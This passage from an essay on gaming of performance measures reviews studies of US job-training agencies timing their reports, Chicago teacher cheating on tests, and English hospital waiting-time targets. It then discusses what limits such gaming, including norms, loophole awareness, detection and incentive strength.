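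The model also covers plain manipulation if one of the tasks, such as altering an answer sheet, raises the measure but has no value of its own.

### Job centres, classrooms and hospitals

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke tested for manipulation using records from the training agencies that ran a large US programme under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. Agencies earned awards partly for the share of trainees who had jobs on the day their enrolment officially ended. The agency chose that day, within about 90 days of the end of training.

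An agency that maximized its award would report employed trainees at once, before they could lose their jobs, and wait for the others to find work. In an invented example, 50 of 100 trainees have jobs when training ends. Over the next 90 days, 10 of them lose their jobs, 20 of the other 50 find one, and 5 of those 20 then lose it. If the agency had to report everyone on day 90, it would report 55 jobs. By choosing the best day for each trainee, it can report 70 without helping anyone. Courty and Marschke found that real agencies timed their reports in the predicted direction, and they found evidence that this manipulation made the programme less efficient.

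The measure also counted trainees who would have found work anyway as successes, so the programme could score well even if the training achieved little. In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith found a weak and sometimes negative relationship between the programme's short-term measures and estimates of how much training raised later earnings.

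Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for outright cheating in *Rotten Apples* (2003). They examined several years of test results from elementary schools in Chicago, where low scores could put a school on probation and make pupils repeat a year from 1996 onwards. They flagged classrooms where scores jumped one year but the gains didn't last into the next, and where the answer sheets also contained suspicious patterns, such as identical strings of answers from many pupils. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

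In 2002 the Chicago school system retested more than a hundred classrooms under supervision, which made it possible to check the method. Scores in the suspected classrooms fell on average by more than a school year's worth of learning, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers largely kept their gains. Some of the high scores were therefore fraudulent and others reflected good teaching, and the scores alone weren't enough to tell which were which.

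Cheating in one classroom in twenty can't account for most of the change in scores across the city. In a 2005 paper on the same policy, Jacob found that maths and reading scores rose sharply on the test that carried consequences, but younger pupils did no better on a state test that carried none. Teachers also moved time away from subjects such as science and social studies, placed more pupils in special education and held more pupils back a year. The shift between subjects, which Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, probably mattered more than the cheating because it involved many more teachers and broke no rules.

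English health targets produced clearer gains. From 2001 the government gave hospital organizations public ratings based largely on waiting times, and managers of the worst-rated could lose their jobs. One target required emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

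They also collected evidence of gaming. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside, because the measured wait began only when the patient came in. In some ambulance services, recorded response times clustered just below the eight-minute target. Auditors found that nine hospital organizations had improperly altered their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patients. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director estimated that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result. Bevan and Hood couldn't say how common gaming was, because nobody had audited the data systematically.

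Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye also studied the four-hour target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023). They compared the distribution of waiting times with an estimate of what it would have been without the target. For the patients it affected, the target shortened waits by about 20 minutes and lowered mortality by about 14 per cent. Patients' health shouldn't have improved if hospitals had only falsified their times. The target also distorted medical decisions as expected, since doctors admitted more patients to hospital, which stopped the clock. Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits saved the lives, rather than the extra admissions.

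The distortion went in the direction the theory predicts in all three settings, but the net effect varied. The four-hour target did a great deal of good, probably because a long wait in an emergency department is itself dangerous. The hospital managers had a proxy that was hard to improve without doing some of what its designer wanted, and they weren't obviously worse at gaming than the job agencies.

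### What held gaming back

Even where cheating was rewarded, most people seem not to have cheated. Bevan and Hood divide public servants into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" keep quiet about their failures but don't touch the data. "Reactive gamers" share the goals but manipulate the figures when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" don't share the goals and will manipulate anything. Only the rational maniacs resemble the worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model, who cares about the unmeasured task only as far as it suits him. The job agencies and hospitals that gamed their targets were probably mostly reactive gamers.

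Norms don't always work against manipulation. Thomas Dee and colleagues (2019) found that teachers who graded New York's school-leaving exams inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near a pass mark. The teachers were probably trying to help pupils who had narrowly failed, and pressure on schools to raise results didn't seem to explain the inflation. The practice stopped when the state changed how it graded the exams.

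Greater ability doesn't directly weaken a norm. A brilliant doctor is no more willing to falsify records than a mediocre one. But Alchian's account of imitation suggests how norms can erode without anyone deciding to abandon them. Under uncertainty, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. If hospitals with gamed figures win the best ratings, other hospitals will copy their procedures, perhaps without realizing that these produce good figures rather than good care.

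A loophole is safe from people who don't know about it, and greater ability removes this protection more directly than any other. An agency can't exploit its choice of reporting date until it notices that it has one. Designers learn too, and the training programme's managers later added measures of employment about three months after enrolment ended. Fixing the date closes that loophole, but an agency can still favour applicants who would have found jobs anyway.

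Cheaters who hide their cheating well have less reason to fear detection. Jacob and Levitt caught teachers who filled in the same block of answers for many pupils. A more careful teacher could have avoided detection by changing different answers on each sheet and spreading the gains over two years, so their figure of 4 to 5 per cent is a minimum. They believed that cheap safeguards, such as keeping teachers away from their own pupils' answer sheets, could nearly eliminate such cheating. Because these safeguards remove the opportunity to cheat, they should work better against a clever cheater than a statistical test does.

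Employers can choose to keep incentives weak, but this too protects less against cheating as workers become more able. A $100 bonus won't tempt a teacher who would need $150 worth of effort and risk to fake the results, but it will tempt a more able teacher who needs only $50 worth. To get the same restraint from a more able worker, the employer therefore has to cut the bonus, which also reduces the reward for honest work on the measured task.
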